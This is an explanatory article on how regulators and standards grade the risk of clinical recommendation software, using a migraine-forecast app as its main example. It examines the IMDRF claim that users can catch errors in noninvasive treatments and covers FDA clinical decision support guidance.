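# Noninvasive, checkable clinical recommendations: how software rules grade their risk, and whether users catch the errors

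## What is clinical recommendation software, and how is its risk graded?

Clinical recommendation software takes in data about a person's health and returns a suggestion, such as a diagnosis to consider, a test to order or a dose to take. A doctor, nurse or patient then decides what to do. Some of these programs read brain scans in emergency departments, and others run on a phone and predict whether its owner will have a headache the next day. Regulators treat many of them as medical devices and grade them by risk. The grade largely determines how much outside checking a program needs before anyone can sell it.

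Nerivio, a prescription migraine treatment, is a convenient example. The patient uses a phone app to control a stimulator worn on the upper arm, which delivers electrical pulses without needles. Its maker, Theranica (2026), has announced an app feature called Your Day Ahead, which is meant to help patients anticipate a likely attack and plan for it.

The model uses headache diaries, questionnaires, demographic details and the local weather to predict whether a migraine attack is likely the next day. Researchers tested it on 770,473 daily records from 53,065 users, according to Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتوقع الصداع النصفي*. The most influential input was the average severity of the user's headaches over the previous 30 days.

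The patient then has to decide whether to act on the forecast. Emarat Al Youm's *قريباً .. الذكاء الاصطناعي سيحذرك من نوبة الصداع النصفي قبلها بيوم* (2026) lists sensible responses to a warning: regular sleep and meals, enough water, less stress, and keeping prescribed medicine within reach. Some patients will also treat themselves early, which Sky News Arabia advises against without medical guidance. Patients infer from the forecast whether to prepare, since it makes no explicit recommendation. The study did not test whether patients who receive forecasts have fewer or milder attacks.

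### What makes a program a medical device

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines the term as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. In the Nerivio app, the code that controls the pulses falls outside this definition because it belongs with the stimulator. The forecast could run without a stimulator, so it would meet the definition if Theranica gave it a medical purpose.

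An overlapping term, clinical decision support, refers to software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The migraine forecast is clinical decision support when it is shown to a neurologist, but not when it is shown to the patient on their own phone. The difference matters legally in the United States, where some software for clinicians is exempt from the device rules if the clinician can review the basis of its recommendations.

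How software is classified depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states in the product's specifications, instructions and other information. The same code can therefore count as two different devices. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a companion to the 2014 document, makes this explicit for products that differ only in the setting where their manufacturers expect them to be used.

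Whether software counts as a device sometimes depends on whether the user can check the result. Under UK government guidance, *Appendix 2 clinical calculators*, a calculator is likely to be a device if its intended user cannot easily verify the answer. A manufacturer that claims users can verify the answer needs user studies to prove it.

Once a program counts as a device, it gets a risk class, which legally determines how much outside review it needs before sale. The European Union has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) and assigns software to them mainly by how badly a decision based on its output could hurt someone. The maker of a class I program generally declares for itself that the program meets the law. From class IIa upwards, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that audits the company's quality system, examines its technical files and audits it again after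 launch.

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. Most class I devices need no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. For most class II devices, the manufacturer must show the FDA that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo, as Nerivio did in 2019 according to NeurologyLive (2025). Moving up a class can add months of outside review, which gives manufacturers a reason to word a device's intended purpose modestly.

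### How a wrong output hurts someone

Unlike a badly made needle, which can injure a patient by itself, a wrong migraine forecast does harm only if somebody relies on it. If the app wrongly predicts a clear day, the patient may leave the tablets at home and have an attack at work. If it wrongly predicts an attack, the patient may take a tablet for nothing. Even an unneeded tablet can matter. Tomalin, Kummer and colleagues (2025) note in *Can smartwatches predict migraines?* that one newer group of migraine drugs comes in limited monthly quantities, so a dose used on a false alarm may be missing on a bad day later in the month.

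The harm is usually indirect. The software gives wrong or late information, or none, and the patient is injured by what a person then does or fails to do. But software that controls drug delivery without a person in between can hurt a patient directly. IMDRF also suggests counting a loss of effectiveness as harm, for instance when a program introduces bias into a clinic's decisions, even if nobody can identify an injured patient.

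Risk, in device regulation, means the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Severity can run from an unnecessary test to a shortened life. Probability is more awkward, because experts have no broadly accepted method for estimating how often a piece of software will fail. IMDRF offers a workaround: set the probability of software failure to 1, and estimate the rest from other factors where possible. For software that acts through a person, the reasoning looks something like this:

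P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(the user relies on it, given that it is wrong) × P(injury, given that the user relies on it)

With the first term set to 1, the remaining risk depends on the user and the patient's body. The formula also separates the user's ability to catch mistakes from the gentleness of the treatment, which are easy to confuse. A user who reliably spots mistakes lowers the middle term. A gentle treatment lowers the last term, or makes any injury less severe, even if the user never notices anything wrong.

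### The IMDRF table

The 2014 document contains the best-known scheme for grading this kind of software. An FDA official led the working group that wrote it, and National Law Review lists the other members as regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, along with industry groups and some companies. The group named 16 things that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including how fragile the patient is, how much the user depends on the output and how well the user can detect an error. It based the grade on two broad factors that a manufacturer can describe in a statement of intended purpose.

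One factor is the patient's situation:

- **Critical:** accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration.
- **Serious:** the condition progresses moderately and is often curable, and treatment is neither major nor normally urgent.
- **Non-serious:** the condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment, normally noninvasive (a detail that IMDRF ties to the user's chance of noticing a mistake).

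The other factor is how much the output matters to the decision. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Software that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment. Software that informs clinical management sets out options or gathers information without triggering immediate or near-term action. Together, the two factors determine the software's category, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

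| What the output does | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

A program for a non-serious condition is graded category II at most. If a manufacturer claims several uses for a program, the highest category among them applies.

IMDRF classifies about two dozen examples. Category IV includes software that analyses brain images in acute stroke to tell a clot from a bleed. A clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if the cause is a clot but can kill if it is a bleed, and the doctor has very little time to decide.

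IMDRF places a calculator that works out a diabetic patient's mealtime dose of insulin (a bolus) in category II, because it drives management in a serious situation. This placement is debatable. IMDRF's reason is that treatment of the condition is not normally time critical, which is reasonable for diabetes as a long-term disease, but an insulin overdose can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. The placement is also hard to reconcile with the document's rule that a serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialised professionals. Under that rule, a bolus calculator for patients on their own would move up to category III.

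Category I includes a score that estimates whether healthy people will develop migraine, which is different from forecasting tomorrow's attack. IMDRF classifies the score as "drive", but the reason it gives, that the output will not trigger immediate or near-term action, matches its wording for "inform". The mismatch doesn't change the category here, because both "drive" and "inform" give category I for a non-serious condition. For a serious condition, "drive" would give category II and "inform" category I. The next-day forecast might well be category I too, if migraine keeps its non-serious label. If the app also started the stimulator by itself whenever it expected an attack, that would look like treatment, and the category would be II.

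The IMDRF framework is not law. IMDRF states that it is not a regulatory classification and that regulators would have more work to do before using it as one. The FDA reproduces the table in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, but presents it as a "possible" framework. The framework has influence because many countries adopt or adapt IMDRF's frameworks in their own policies, according to the industry association APACMed (2025). An IMDRF category II program does not automatically belong in class II in the United States or in either of the EU's class II grades.

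### Mistakes on the user's side

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. A family doctor shows it when, after months of sound advice from a program, she accepts its choice of drug without opening the patient's notes. The 2014 document describes the same problem without using the term, warning that users may stop questioning wrong output as they grow used to the software.

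A commission error is following wrong advice, such as when a patient injects an excessive insulin dose shown on the screen. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt. IMDRF gives the example of a program that searches health records for prediabetes and shows doctors only the patients above a set threshold. A doctor makes an omission error by assuming that a patient who wasn't flagged is fine, and so never testing a patient the program missed. This error is hard to catch because the doctor sees no recommendation to disagree with.

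The opposite error is false rejection, which means overriding a correct recommendation. For example, a stroke doctor might dismiss a correct warning of a bleed and give the clot-dissolving drug. Telling users to be more sceptical may reduce commission errors but increase false rejections.

About 91 of every 100 attacks that the migraine model predicted did occur. The model caught 80% of the days with attacks and, according to Emarat Al Youm, correctly identified 83% of the days without. These figures are consistent only if roughly 69 of every 100 recorded days were attack days. That share is high, but the study's registry entry, Veeva's *Machine learning assessment of next day migraine likelihood*, shows that the researchers recruited from people who had filed diaries or pre-treatment reports, and people in pain have more reason to file them.

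Over 100 such days, the model would give about 60 warnings, 55 of them right, and about 40 all-clears, 14 of them wrong. Most decisions to ignore a warning would therefore be false rejections. A patient who left the tablets at home after every all-clear would need them on about one in three of those days.

The same 80% and 83% might not hold for someone who has an attack on only one day in ten. If they did, about two warnings in three would be false, but an all-clear would be right about 97% of the time.

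## Why are noninvasive treatments thought to let users catch errors?

In its 2014 framework, IMDRF assumes that users can catch mistakes for every condition it labels non-serious, much as a patient who trusts a wrong migraine forecast finds out within a day. The only reason it gives is that interventions for such conditions are normally noninvasive, "providing the user the ability to detect erroneous recommendations". It doesn't define "noninvasive" or explain why a treatment being noninvasive would help anyone notice that it is the wrong one.

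### The wording of the 2014 framework

The user's ability to detect wrong output first appears in section 4, on IMDRF's list of 16 influences on patient safety. It isn't part of either factor in the category table, and IMDRF says that such items are still important but don't affect the category. Under that rule, two programs with the same purpose belong in the same category, even if one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes mistakes that are hard to notice.

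IMDRF returns to error detection in section 5.2, where it defines the three situations. For non-serious situations, it says users can detect errors because treatment is noninvasive. For serious situations, it uses almost the same words, but the reason it gives is that treatment is normally not urgent. It doesn't say that users can detect errors in critical situations, and it warns that urgency could affect the user's ability to "reflect on the output information".

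The grading therefore presumes from the disease whether users can detect errors, rather than assessing detection for each product. The manufacturer never has to demonstrate that users catch errors. The statement that determines the software's category covers the purpose of the output, the patient's situation and the software's core functions, but not how often users notice a wrong answer. IMDRF proposes no test for this and gives no detection rate. Its reference list consists of standards, earlier regulatory documents, software engineering guides and one book on system safety.

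Having the "ability" to catch an error also doesn't mean a user will catch it. A doctor with a week to think about a recommendation has the opportunity to find the mistake in it, but whether she does depends on whether she looks, what she knows and how wrong the recommendation seems.

There is a decent case for setting the risk category without measuring how often users catch errors. Manufacturers need to know the category before they have a finished product to test. If a clear screen design could lower the category, manufacturers would claim to have one. Grading by disease is crude, but manufacturers would find it harder to manipulate.

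Software for mild conditions may get a low category simply because the conditions are mild, with the clause about detection adding nothing. This explanation works fairly well for non-serious situations but less well for serious ones, where, by IMDRF's own definition, timely treatment can matter for avoiding long-term, irreversible consequences. If users can't detect errors in serious situations, mildness isn't enough to justify the low category.

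### The argument behind the wording

The missing steps are easy to fill in. Suppose an app recommends neck exercises to someone with frequent headaches. The advice isn't urgent, so the patient can think about it or ask a physiotherapist. If the headaches get worse, the patient will feel it and can stop, and the neck will probably recover. The patient has time to think, the effect is observable and the treatment is reversible. An emergency operation based on a wrong diagnosis has none of these features, or has them only in part.

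This argument is reasonable for neck exercises, but it conflates two kinds of detection. In detection before action, the user recognises that the recommendation is wrong and does not follow it. In detection after action, someone follows the recommendation and then notices the effect in time to reverse or limit the harm. Time to think helps mainly with detection before action, while an observable effect and a reversible step help only with detection after action.

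A noninvasive treatment offers a better chance of undoing a mistake afterwards, but noninvasiveness has little to do with whether users catch the mistake before acting. Bad advice about neck exercises is no easier to recognise on a screen than bad advice about spinal surgery. It may well get less scrutiny, because a proposed operation normally involves a surgeon, a consent form and perhaps a second opinion.

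IMDRF's phrase about detecting "erroneous recommendations" therefore suits its serious category, where the reason is time, better than its non-serious one, where the reason is noninvasiveness. (Non-serious conditions also progress slowly, which gives the user time as well, but IMDRF does not attach the claim about detection to that feature.)

### A simple model of lasting harm

The two kinds of detection fit into one formula:

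lasting harms = recommendations × error rate × (1 − detection before action) × (1 − detection after action)

The first bracket is the share of wrong recommendations that users follow. The second is the share of those followed recommendations whose effects nobody reverses in time. The model counts every wrong recommendation that gets through both checks as a lasting harm, although many would have little effect, so it overestimates harm in this respect.

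The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recommendations (2%) are wrong. If users reject 60% of the wrong ones, they follow the other 80. If they reverse 90% of those in time, 8 cause lasting harm, compared with all 80 if the treatment can't be reversed.

If the treatment is still noninvasive but the errors are plausible, users might reject only 20% of them and reverse only 40% of the ones they follow.

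| Illustrative case | Users reject | Users follow | Users reverse in time | Lasting harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle treatment, noticeable errors | 120 of 200 | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Irreversible treatment, noticeable errors | 120 of 200 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Gentle treatment, plausible errors | 40 of 200 | 160 | 64 | 96 |

A noninvasive treatment whose errors look plausible can do more lasting harm than an irreversible one whose errors are easy to notice. Whether this happens in practice depends on how often users catch the errors, so it matters that the framework contains no detection rates.

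The number of lasting harms is also sensitive to small changes in a high detection rate. Starting from the first row, lasting harms double if detection after action falls from 90% to 80%, because the share of errors missed rises from 10% to 20%. Detection before action would have to fall from 60% to 20% to have the same effect. An argument that relies on a very high rate of reversal therefore needs good evidence for that rate.

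Multiplying two separately measured rates can also mislead, because errors that get past the first check may be harder to catch at the second. Suppose that 100 of 200 errors are obvious, and users would catch all of them at either check. The other 100 are plausible, and users catch 20% of them before acting and 40% of the rest after. Across all 200 errors, users would catch 60% at the first check and 70% at the second if they saw them all there. Multiplying the miss rates predicts 24 lasting harms (200 × 0.4 × 0.3). The true number is 48, because the 80 errors that reach the second check are all plausible and users catch only 40% of them.

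The model leaves out the harm done when users reject correct recommendations. If the same users also override 5% of the 9,800 correct ones, 490 patients miss good advice, compared with the 120 who avoid bad advice. Each loss may be small for a mild condition, but the model should include it.

### Cases that strain the argument

False reassurance is probably the worst case for the 2014 reasoning. When a program wrongly finds nothing amiss, the patient gets no treatment, which is noninvasive but produces no reaction to observe. IMDRF puts a score that predicts stroke or heart disease in category II, on the grounds that treatment is not normally time critical. If the score is too low, the doctor may prescribe nothing, the patient may feel well for years, and the first sign of the mistake could be a stroke. A fault in QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator that British family doctors use, went unnoticed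 in one records system for years.

A wrong migraine all-clear is also false reassurance, but unlike with the heart score, the patient finds out quickly, by the next evening. Even fast feedback can come too late, though. IMDRF puts software that anticipates asthma episodes in category I. A patient who gets a wrong all-clear from it will notice the attack, but may not have an inhaler within reach.

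Slow disease gives the user more time before acting, but makes errors harder to see afterwards. If a symptom score worsens by 1 point a year on the right treatment and by 2 on the wrong one, and a clinic can measure it only to within 3 points, the difference will take about three years to detect. By then the patient has lost 3 more points than on the right treatment, and may not get them back. IMDRF specifies that non-serious conditions progress predictably as well as slowly, so a doctor can look for errors by comparing the patient with the expected course. But many minor chronic complaints go up and down by themselves, and people tend to start a treatment when they feel worst, so even a useless one will often seem to work for a while.

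Some noninvasive treatments are dangerous. In external radiotherapy, a machine directs radiation at a tumour from outside the body. Too high a dose can permanently damage healthy tissue, and some of the damage appears only months or years later. IMDRF puts radiotherapy planning software in category III because cancer is a critical condition. That grade is sensible, but it is based on the disease. Assuming that users can detect errors because the treatment is noninvasive would have given the wrong answer.

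Insulin is an exception in the opposite direction. It is normally injected, but a patient with a glucose meter can often see within an hour or two that a dose was wrong, and can eat sugar if it was too high. An overdose is dangerous, but it is easier to notice and correct than errors in many noninvasive treatments.

The oddest case is one of IMDRF's own examples, a phone program that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. IMDRF classifies this as treatment in a serious situation because it is not normally time critical. Under the framework's definition, this lack of urgency means the user can detect wrong output, even though the user is asleep. If the program misses a pause in breathing, nobody will notice before or after, except perhaps someone sharing the bed.

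Some errors look plausible at both checks for the same reason. Say a program attributes back pain to a muscle strain when the cause is something else, and recommends exercise. The clinician finds this believable, since most back pain has no serious cause. When the pain gets worse, she attributes that to the exercise, which often makes a strained back sorer at first. Because she believes the problem is a strain, she both accepts the recommendation and dismisses the evidence against it. In the model, both detection rates fall together for such errors.

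### Patients without professional support

The rule that treats a serious situation as critical for unsupported lay users is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A patient at home has as much time to think as a doctor, and often more, so the rule would have no purpose if time alone made errors detectable. IMDRF seems to accept here that detection depends on what the user knows, which the situation alone doesn't determine.

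There is no matching rule for non-serious situations, so software for lay users stays in the lower category. IMDRF may have thought the stakes too small to need one, or it may have assumed that anyone can notice when a noninvasive treatment is going wrong. The second assumption is plausible for a rash or a sore neck, but much less so for a hearing test that wrongly reports normal hearing.

Because this rule is missing, relabelling a condition from non-serious to serious moves software for unsupported lay users up two categories if it treats the condition or drives its management, since serious then counts as critical. For example, IMDRF puts sound therapy for tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, in category III as treatment in a serious situation, although playing sounds to someone is about as noninvasive as treatment can be. If tinnitus were labelled non-serious, the software would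 be in category II. With the serious label, the lay-user rule would put it in category IV for patients using it alone, the same category as software that reads brain scans in acute stroke.

IMDRF doesn't apply the rule consistently in its own examples. Software that people use to assess their own hearing loss is in category I, as information in a serious situation, but the rule would put it in category II if they have no professional support. IMDRF also doesn't specify what counts as support. A specialist who reviews each result clearly does, but some manufacturers might also count a line in the instructions that tells patients to talk to their doctor.

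### How risk-management standards treat the user's check

Engineers had ways of giving credit for human checking well before 2014, and most come with conditions that the IMDRF framework lacks.

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an article from Britain's standards body, BSI, explains that manufacturers following the standard choose risk controls in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is a design that rules out the dangerous situation. If that isn't possible, the manufacturer adds protective measures such as barriers or alarms. The last choice is to give users information, including warnings, instructions and training.

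For a program that calculates doses, the first option might be a fixed limit that the output can never exceed. An alarm when the new dose is double the previous one would be a protective measure, and an instruction to check every dose would be information. A user noticing a mistake without prompting doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, but it is closest to information, the last on the list. The 2014 framework in effect relies on this least preferred kind of control and doesn't require the manufacturer to provide it.

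According to BSI, the manufacturer must also verify that each control works, then re-estimate the remaining risk and check that the control has introduced no new risk. An alarm that sounds too often could introduce one. If the risk is still too high and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer can weigh the benefits against it or narrow the intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If neither is enough, it must abandon the product.

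IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, comes closer to the IMDRF argument. Manufacturers using it put software in safety class A, B or C, according to the injury a failure could cause. Class C covers death and serious injury, and is the default if the manufacturer doesn't classify the software. As in the risk formula, the manufacturer assumes a probability of 1 that the software will fail. It may then take account of controls outside the software. One of the examples given by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, is a user who checks the values before a device or a person acts on them.

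A human check can therefore lower the safety class, even to A if the remaining risk is acceptable. But the manufacturer has to show that the check is effective, which according to the Johner Institute usually takes usability tests, in which someone watches people use the product. Such a test could show that users miss errors they had the chance to catch.

IEC 62304 also treats human and software checkers differently. A component that monitors another component of the same software system can reduce risk, but it can't lower the safety class. A person can lower it, and so can a second system on its own hardware. This is presumably because two parts of one program may fail together, while a person ought to fail for different reasons. But a user who has come to trust the program is not very independent of it, and if its error is plausible, the user's judgement may fail in the same place.

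The benefit of a lower safety class is less paperwork. For class A, a manufacturer documents the software's requirements, system tests and release. Class B adds the architecture and more verification, and class C adds the detailed design. The class doesn't determine how much outside review the product needs. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide to the European version of the standard, states that the safety classes don't map to Europe's legal risk classes. The Johner Institute thinks arguments about the class are mostly a waste of time, and advises manufacturers to develop everything to class C. A draft of the next edition would cut the three classes to two, but the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that publication might be delayed until 2029.

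In failure mode and effects analysis, an older method from general engineering, a team lists the ways a product can fail and scores each one, commonly from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. Suppose a dose error scores 8 for severity and 3 for frequency. The priority number is 48 if the team thinks users will easily spot the error and gives it a 2 for detection, but 216 if the team thinks users will almost never spot it and gives it a 9.

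The scores are less precise than they look. A detection score of 4 does not mean that an error is twice as hard to find as one with a score of 2, so multiplying the scores has no real justification. They also suit factories better than clinics. A factory can plant faulty parts on the line and count how many its inspectors find. For clinical software, the inspector is often a busy doctor or a patient, and the manufacturer controls neither. Even so, a team that gives a product a 2 has to defend that score to colleagues, whereas the 2014 framework in effect gives every non-serious use the same favourable score in advance.

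### What IMDRF added in 2025

The 2025 companion document did not replace the 2014 framework. During the consultation, EFPIA (2024), the European pharmaceutical industry federation, warned that some readers had mistaken the draft for a replacement. It asked for a sentence saying that it was not one, which IMDRF included in the final text. The 2014 sentence about noninvasive treatment therefore still applies, although the new document does not repeat it.

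Most of the new material on detection consists of questions for manufacturers. Does the user have enough time to review the basis for the output? Does understanding the output take expertise, or access to someone who has it? Could frequent notifications dull the user's attention? Could harm appear long after the software was used? These questions are much more useful than asking whether a treatment is invasive, because each concerns something that plausibly affects whether people notice errors. However, they are optional, as IMDRF calls them examples that may be helpful, and none of them addresses what share of wrong outputs users catch.

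The document also describes four degrees of autonomy, which correspond to the first check in the harm model. Independent software affects care without any user intervention, so the user can't catch an error before it takes effect. Conditionally independent software skips the user only for some results, such as scans it classifies as normal. Supervised software acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it, so that person has to notice the error in time. With non-autonomous software, the user considers the output and then decides. The 2014 argument depends on the user being able to review every recommendation without hurry, which only non-autonomous software allows.

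Explainability has three levels. At the lowest, users get no explanation of the output or can't evaluate it. At the middle level, they get a partial explanation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that most influenced the result. At the highest, they can follow the logic, as with a decision tree. In the 2014 framework, IMDRF suggested that being open about a program's limitations could help users question its output. In 2025, IMDRF treated explainability as relevant to risk but didn't estimate how many more errors users catch at each level.

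The risk chapter centres on information hazards, such as diagnostic information that is wrong, late or missing. These hazards complicate the argument that users can catch errors, because they may leave no visible sign. A result that never arrived is much harder for a patient to notice than a burn from a faulty device, unless somebody was expecting the result.

IMDRF works through one full example, the program that searches health records for prediabetes. It counts in the program's favour that the output is routine and clinicians can take their time reviewing it. It also recognises that clinicians see nothing about patients below the threshold, and that harm to those patients could come much later. It concludes that the risks may not have a notably high impact.

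That conclusion may be right, given how slowly prediabetes develops, but the time for review does little to support it. More time helps only with the patients on the list. For the patients the program misses, detection before action is zero however much time the clinician has. IMDRF also says that routine care offers other data for identifying symptoms of prediabetes. Prediabetes usually has no symptoms, so in practice this means another blood test, which is the step skipped in an omission error.

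A shorter pair of examples shows that patients can notice a failure without being able to do anything about it. Some patients use pain-relief software alongside prescribed painkillers, and others use it because they can't take painkillers. IMDRF considers the second use riskier because the software is then a single point of failure. If it fails, patients in both groups will know they are still in pain, but those in the second group have nothing else to turn to. The 2014 argument treats observing the effect as a safeguard, but it does very little for these patients.

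Another pair of examples concerns software that shows trends from a wearable heart monitor to people with heart failure. In one version only the patient sees the trends, and in the other a clinician sees them too. IMDRF suggests that the clinician may make some hazards less likely, because the patient no longer has to work out alone when the data are worth reporting. But it does not assume that a trained user automatically reduces risk, because the software must now properly inform two different audiences.

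IMDRF also advises manufacturers to categorise software before they apply any risk controls, but it doesn't say whether the user's check is a control. If it is, as under IEC 62304, it should not count towards the category, and the clauses about detection don't belong in the 2014 definitions. If the check is part of the setting in which people use the software, it can count, but then the claim that users catch errors is a factual claim about that setting, which a manufacturer could test like any other.

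## When does a clinician's ability to review a recommendation exempt software from device rules?

The IMDRF framework can put a program in a lower risk category on the presumption that users catch errors, and US law can exempt a program from the device rules altogether on a similar presumption. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker of exempt software needs no FDA review before selling it and has no duty under the device rules to report injuries afterwards.

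### The four criteria

The wording is in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. A software function has to meet four criteria, which the FDA numbers as follows:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
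3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, the intent being that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input data. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. The reasoning seems to be that a doctor can judge one glucose value unaided but can't check a gene-sequencing file by eye.

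Criterion 3 limits the exemption to software that advises health care professionals, a broad term that covers nurses, pharmacists, dentists, clinical social workers and technologists as well as doctors. Software that advises patients or their caregivers remains a device however clearly it explains its recommendations, so the migraine forecast on a patient's phone doesn't qualify. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk patient software.

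None of the criteria concerns invasiveness. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that suggests intravenous fluids for a hospital patient and one that ranks chemotherapy drugs, if it explains the ranking well enough. A program that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is a device, because it analyses a signal and gives a specific diagnosis, even though a wrong diagnosis of bronchitis usually does far less damage than chemotherapy can.

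Criterion 4 serves the same purpose as error detection in the IMDRF framework. Both schemes accept lighter oversight because a person decides whether to act on the software's output. IMDRF infers that person's ability to catch errors from the disease, whereas Congress tied it to what the software discloses. Congress's approach is an improvement because the FDA can inspect those disclosures. But the criterion requires only that the software be intended to give users the opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation. A program could meet it even if most users accepted every recommendation without doing so.

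The health secretary can bring exempt software back under the device rules after finding that using it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. The secretary must also consider the severity of possible harm, which the four criteria leave out, and whether clinicians have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's recommendations, which again concerns their chance to catch errors. Software that meets the legal test for class III stays a device even if it meets the four criteria.

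Such a finding would need evidence, and Congress asked for a report every two years on the benefits and risks of exempt software. The first, FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018), found more benefits than risks. However, the agency included evidence of any quality, covered only about the first 20 months after the law passed, and said the effects might not be clear yet.

### What the clinician should be able to see

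FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance that gives the agency's current reading of the law but binds neither the agency nor manufacturers. For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover four things.

The manufacturer should state the product's purpose, which professionals will use it and which patients it is for. It should also list the medical information the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain each item, why it matters and how good the data must be.

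The longest recommendation is that the manufacturer should describe the algorithm in plain language, including its general approach (such as a panel of experts or machine learning), the data behind it and the results of validation studies. A doctor with an 85-year-old patient could then see if the program had not been tested on people over 75.

Finally, the output should give relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is unknown. It should flag missing or corrupted values for the clinician, because a recommendation that looks sound may depend on them.

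In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads the records of a patient with end-stage kidney disease and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and indicates whether expected information was missing from the record. A kidney specialist who knows that one of the patient's details is out of date has a good chance of spotting the resulting error.

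The FDA doesn't generally ask manufacturers to show that this works. It says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but doesn't specify which. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), someone asked what usability evidence would be suitable. An official replied that the agency had no specific recommendations, but might request information on testing if it doubted that a product met Criterion 4. The UK guidance on clinical calculators is stricter because it requires manufacturers to support a claim that users can verify the answer with user studies.

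Even a usability test might not measure whether doctors catch errors. A manufacturer could show that 95% of doctors find and understand the explanation without including a wrong recommendation in the test.

### Urgency and automation bias

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. A program that warns of sepsis or recommends transferring a stroke patient to another hospital is therefore a device, even if it fully discloses that basis.

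The agency connects this rule to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because users can't properly consider other information. Its only citation for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply that clinicians with plenty of time are free of the bias. Users may fail to check a recommendation because they lack time or because they trust the software, and more time addresses only the first reason. Extra time also doesn't help with omission errors, because a patient whom the software leaves out has no recommendation to review.

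The FDA and IMDRF disagree about whether a mealtime insulin calculator supports time-critical decisions. IMDRF treats the calculator as not time critical, but in the FDA's examples, one used by a diabetic patient fails Criterion 4 because it supports time-critical decisions. The FDA seems to judge urgency by the dose and IMDRF by the disease, and the dose is the better guide for insulin.

But the FDA doesn't define "time-critical", and its examples are hard to reconcile. It counts software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care as time-critical, but apparently not software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests intravenous fluids. At the March briefing, officials said that software isn't a device merely because it is used in acute care or an intensive care unit. An alert can also be exempt if the clinician has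 time to consider its basis.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The statute has not changed since 2016, but the FDA's interpretation of it has changed repeatedly. *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, by the law firm Akin Gump, noted that the final guidance from September 2022 was much narrower than the 2019 draft. The January 2026 version partly reversed that narrowing.

| Feature | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
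|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails Criterion 3 | Same policy, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Urgent decision | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Account of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which could include logic or methods |

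The largest change concerns single recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) treated software as directing the clinician if it produced one answer instead of a list. The agency reasoned that automation bias made a user "more likely to accept a single output as correct" without considering other information. It dropped that warning in 2026. It kept the general definition of automation bias but moved it from the discussion of Criterion 3 to that of Criterion 4. Of the factors that make the bias worse, it kept only urgency.

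The new policy on single recommendations is enforcement discretion, which means the software is legally still a device but the FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to it. For the manufacturer, this is nearly as good as an exemption but less secure, because the FDA could withdraw the policy by revising its guidance. To bring exempt software back under the device rules, it would have to make a formal finding and publish an order.

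Moving urgency out of Criterion 3 has a limited effect, because software must meet all four criteria and urgent software already failed Criterion 4 in 2022. The move does make the reasoning tidier, as urgency now counts against software only because it takes away the time for review.

A less noticed change concerns how manufacturers describe the algorithm. In 2022, the FDA asked for plain-language background on the inputs, the logic or methods, the datasets and the validation. In the corresponding sentence in 2026, it asks for adequate background on "underlying sources", and it has added a warning against overloading the user. Separate recommendations on data and validation remain, and officials said at the briefing that the advice had not fundamentally changed. Still, manufacturers now have more room to describe an algorithm in general terms. Users may be more likely to read shorter explanations,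 so they could catch more errors or fewer.

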